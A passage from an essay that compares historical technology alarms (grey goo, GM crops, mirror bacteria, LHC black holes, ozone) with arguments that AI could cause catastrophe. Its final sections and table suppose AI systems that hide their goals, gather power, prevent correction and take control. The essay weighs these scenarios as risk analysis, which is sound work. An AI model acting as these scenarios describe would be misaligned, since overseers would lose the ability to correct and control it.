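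The first argument is about whether grey goo could happen, and the second is about whether anyone would have a reason to build it. The second did more to end the alarm. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were possible in theory, so the fear was never refuted, but nobody needed such machines. People had also worked on safeguards in the meantime, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), traces from Drexler's book to guidelines drafted in 1999 and 2000.

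Warnings about AI are unlikely to lapse for the same reason. Companies are trying to build systems that act on their own across a wide range of tasks, because customers will pay for them.

### Genetically modified crops

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues made a case for severe limits on genetically modified crops that is mostly about probability, not biology. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish harm that stays local from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. A gambler who keeps taking a small risk of losing everything will eventually lose everything. If the chance of ruin is p each time and someone takes it n times, the chance of ruin at some point is

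1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh it.

They apply this to modified crops because the crops can breed with wild plants, grow over huge areas and end up in most people's food. They consider traditional breeding safer because it happens slowly and in many places, so a harmful variety dies out before it spreads. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits, because the effects of a reactor accident are local and well studied.

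Taleb and colleagues' grounds for worrying about modified crops don't apply to the lift or the gramophone, so this is not a novelty alarm. However, they never specify the ruin, and they think scientists can establish that a risk is systemic "without determining the specifics of such a risk". The claim that modified genes spread is at level 3, because people have found modified plants growing wild. The claim that this would bring down an ecosystem or the food supply is at level 1 at best.

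Trevor Charles, a microbiologist, asked for examples of mechanisms. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) gives examples of cascades from other fields, such as bank failures and blackouts, in which damage passes between connected parts. It also suggests some specific harms to health, including pesticides in food and changes to the way cells regulate themselves. But it argues that these are beside the point, because "we do not need evidence of harm", and compares the request for biology to asking a roulette expert whether he is a carpenter.

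David Ropeik, a writer on risk, replied in Big Think that the mathematics may not require knowledge of biology, but claims that biological processes will lead to ruin do. I think he is right, as the roulette comparison shows. A probability expert can calculate a gambler's chances because he knows how many slots the wheel has. Nobody knows whether modified crops could cause ruin, and only biologists could find out.

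The formula also applies only when each risk is new and independent. Suppose a crop has a one in 10,000 chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause ruin in its first season. If that season passes without ruin, the crop doesn't have the flaw, and farmers could plant it 10,000 more times without adding to the risk. The risk accumulates only if companies keep introducing new crops or if a flaw might take effect at any time.

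Other critics attacked "GMO" as a category. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, argues that modified crops share no feature that would make them dangerous as a group, since engineers change different genes for different purposes. In a 2015 article for the Genetic Literacy Project, *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, he mocked the step from a principle meant only for the apocalypse to a ban on crops. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, agreed that almost no risk of extinction is tolerable, but asked whether a tiny, permanent harm also counts as infinite.

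In 2016, after two decades of commercial planting, a committee convened by the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on genetically engineered crops. It found no substantiated difference in health risk between modified and conventional crops, and no conclusive evidence that modified crops had caused environmental problems, but it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect (National Academies, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, press release, 2016).

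This would not satisfy Taleb and colleagues, who say that a good record doesn't prove safety, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't. They would accept a very long record as evidence, but they don't say how long. They have a point about small risks. If modified crops had a 10% chance of causing ruin each year, the probability of 20 years without ruin would be only 12%. If the chance were one in 10,000 a year, 20 years without ruin would be almost certain. Experience can therefore rule out a large risk fairly quickly but not a tiny one, and without a mechanism there is nothing else to check.

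### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala warns that the immune system's molecules would fail to fit a mirror bacterium's, just as her left glove won't fit her right hand.

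Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe how a disaster could happen:

1. Somebody builds a mirror bacterium, perhaps by assembling a cell from mirror-image parts.
2. It escapes from the laboratory by accident, or somebody releases it.
3. It grows on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside animals.
4. It enters people, animals and plants through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, as ordinary bacteria do all the time.
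5. Immune systems mostly fail to recognise it, so it multiplies until it kills its host.
6. Viruses that attack bacteria can't infect it and many predators can't digest it, so it also spreads in soil and water.
7. People can't produce and distribute mirror antibiotics or resistant crops widely enough to stop it.

Scientists have tested several of these links without making a mirror bacterium. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can grow well on nutrients that have no handedness. Mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally lets the immune system display pieces of an invader, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. These links are at level 3. The deadly infection and the spread through whole ecosystems are at level 2, because scientists infer them from how the parts behave.

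Some of the group's 38 authors had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. They write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. That wording is typical of a novelty alarm, but here it follows a specific analysis. One author, Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that the group did not yet have enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

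Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would still allow research on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs. They can recommend a ban despite such incomplete evidence because the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria are limited and there are other ways to make the molecules. They also have time, since they think the technology is at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years.

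### Why some alarms could be resolved

The amount of detail in a warning does not explain which alarms people could resolve. Drexler described a process and gave a doubling time, but his warning was never tested. Molina and Rowland based their warning on laboratory chemistry and still missed the chemical route that did the most damage to the ozone layer.

Physicists resolved the first two alarms because each disaster required a step that they could check without running the risk. A burning atmosphere has to gain more energy than it loses, and a dangerous black hole has to grow quickly in the Earth without destroying white dwarfs. Physicists could also assume the worst about everything they didn't know in both cases, because the laws of physics limited how bad the worst could be.

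This method doesn't work for AI at present. The worst-case assumptions about a future AI system are that it hides its goals perfectly and plans better than all of its opponents, and these assumptions always lead to catastrophe. That doesn't make catastrophe likely, because the assumptions may be false. But it means nobody can reassure people about AI the way Giddings and Mangano reassured them about the LHC until somebody finds a firm limit on what such a system could do. Physical limits might provide one. For example, an AI system can't do more computing than its chips allow, though nobody knows how much computing it would need to take control.

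The fear about black holes could also be checked against natural evidence, because cosmic rays have been hitting stars for billions of years, but there is no comparable evidence for mirror bacteria or artificial superintelligence.

Observed damage settled the debate over the ozone alarm. This was acceptable because the damage was partial, developed over years and could be reversed. Defenders of the arguments for AI catastrophe expect the worst damage from AI to have none of these features.

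The alarms about modified crops and nanomachines remained unresolved for different reasons. Taleb and colleagues never named a particular catastrophe, so biologists didn't know what to look for. Drexler did name one, but it involved a machine that nobody had designed, so there was nothing to examine. The alarm about mirror bacteria can be partly tested, because scientists can study the molecules now and might find that the immune system copes better than they fear.

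### The AI argument beside the six cases

The table grades the links of the AI argument and pairs each with the case it most resembles.

| Link in the AI argument | Level | Closest case | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives a language model a broader or different goal than its developers intended | 3 | CFCs in 1974 | Researchers have seen the steps separately but can't predict the size or form of the effect |
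| The wrong goal becomes lasting and opposes people | 2 | Mirror bacteria | It is an inference from tests on parts or weaker versions |
| Power is useful for most goals | 4 in simple worlds | LHC black holes | The calculation is exact, but its starting conditions may not exist |
| A trained system seeks access and resources to finish a narrow task | 3 | Modified crops | People have seen the spread, but not the ruin that might follow |
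| A system gathers general-purpose power, keeps it and prevents correction | 2 | Mirror bacteria | An invader would have to beat every defence at once |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | 3 | CFCs in 1974 | People can measure the build-up but disagree about its effects |
| Each improvement brings the next one sooner | 2 | Nanomachines | The doubling is easy to calculate, but nobody knows when the supplies run out |
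| People run out of time to correct a fault | 2 | Mirror bacteria | Countermeasures may exist but arrive too late |
| An AI system reaches the last survivors, and an economy runs without people | 2 | Nanomachines | Nobody has built a machine that can do it |
| An AI system makes the Earth uninhabitable with greenhouse gases | 4 for the gases, barely 2 for AI's part | LHC black holes | The end of the chain is well understood and the beginning is doubtful |
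| People hand decisions over to software | 3 | CFCs in 1974 | It is already happening, and each step looks harmless |
| People lose influence that they can never regain | 2 | Modified crops | No period of waiting would show that the harm is permanent |

Researchers have not been able to rule out any of the links by calculation, as physicists did with the ignition of the atmosphere. The question of whether AI will speed up its own improvement does have the same form, however. The physicists asked whether the energy gained exceeded the energy lost, and AI researchers ask whether r, the return to research effort, is above 1. But the physicists could put an upper limit on the gains, whereas published estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6. A sceptic who compares fear of AI to the fear of igniting the atmosphere would need a similar limit.

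Comparing AI with CFCs has a weakness in the other direction, because Molina and Rowland's causal chain was short and chemists could check all of its reactions in the laboratory, whereas the AI argument needs several links at level 2 in a row. The ozone hole shows that damage can be worse than predicted, but it does not show that a long chain of unobserved steps will hold.

Soares refuses to say how an AI system would kill everyone, much as Taleb refuses to specify the ruin. Taleb and colleagues don't explain why widespread crops would do lasting harm, but Soares does give a reason to expect harm, which is that a capable system would be working against people. He leaves out only how it would kill them. If the earlier steps in his argument held, this omission would matter much less than theirs.

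Overall, the AI argument most resembles the warning about mirror bacteria. Both describe how something that does not yet exist could cause harm, and researchers can test parts of each process in safer forms. Tests on mirror molecules are more reliable, because a mirror protein has the same shape in a test tube as it would in a living mirror bacterium, while a strong AI system may behave badly even if a weaker one behaved well. Biologists gave up little when they agreed not to make mirror bacteria, but a government that banned advanced AI would give up possible cures and a great deal of income, and would have to persuade its rivals to ban it too.
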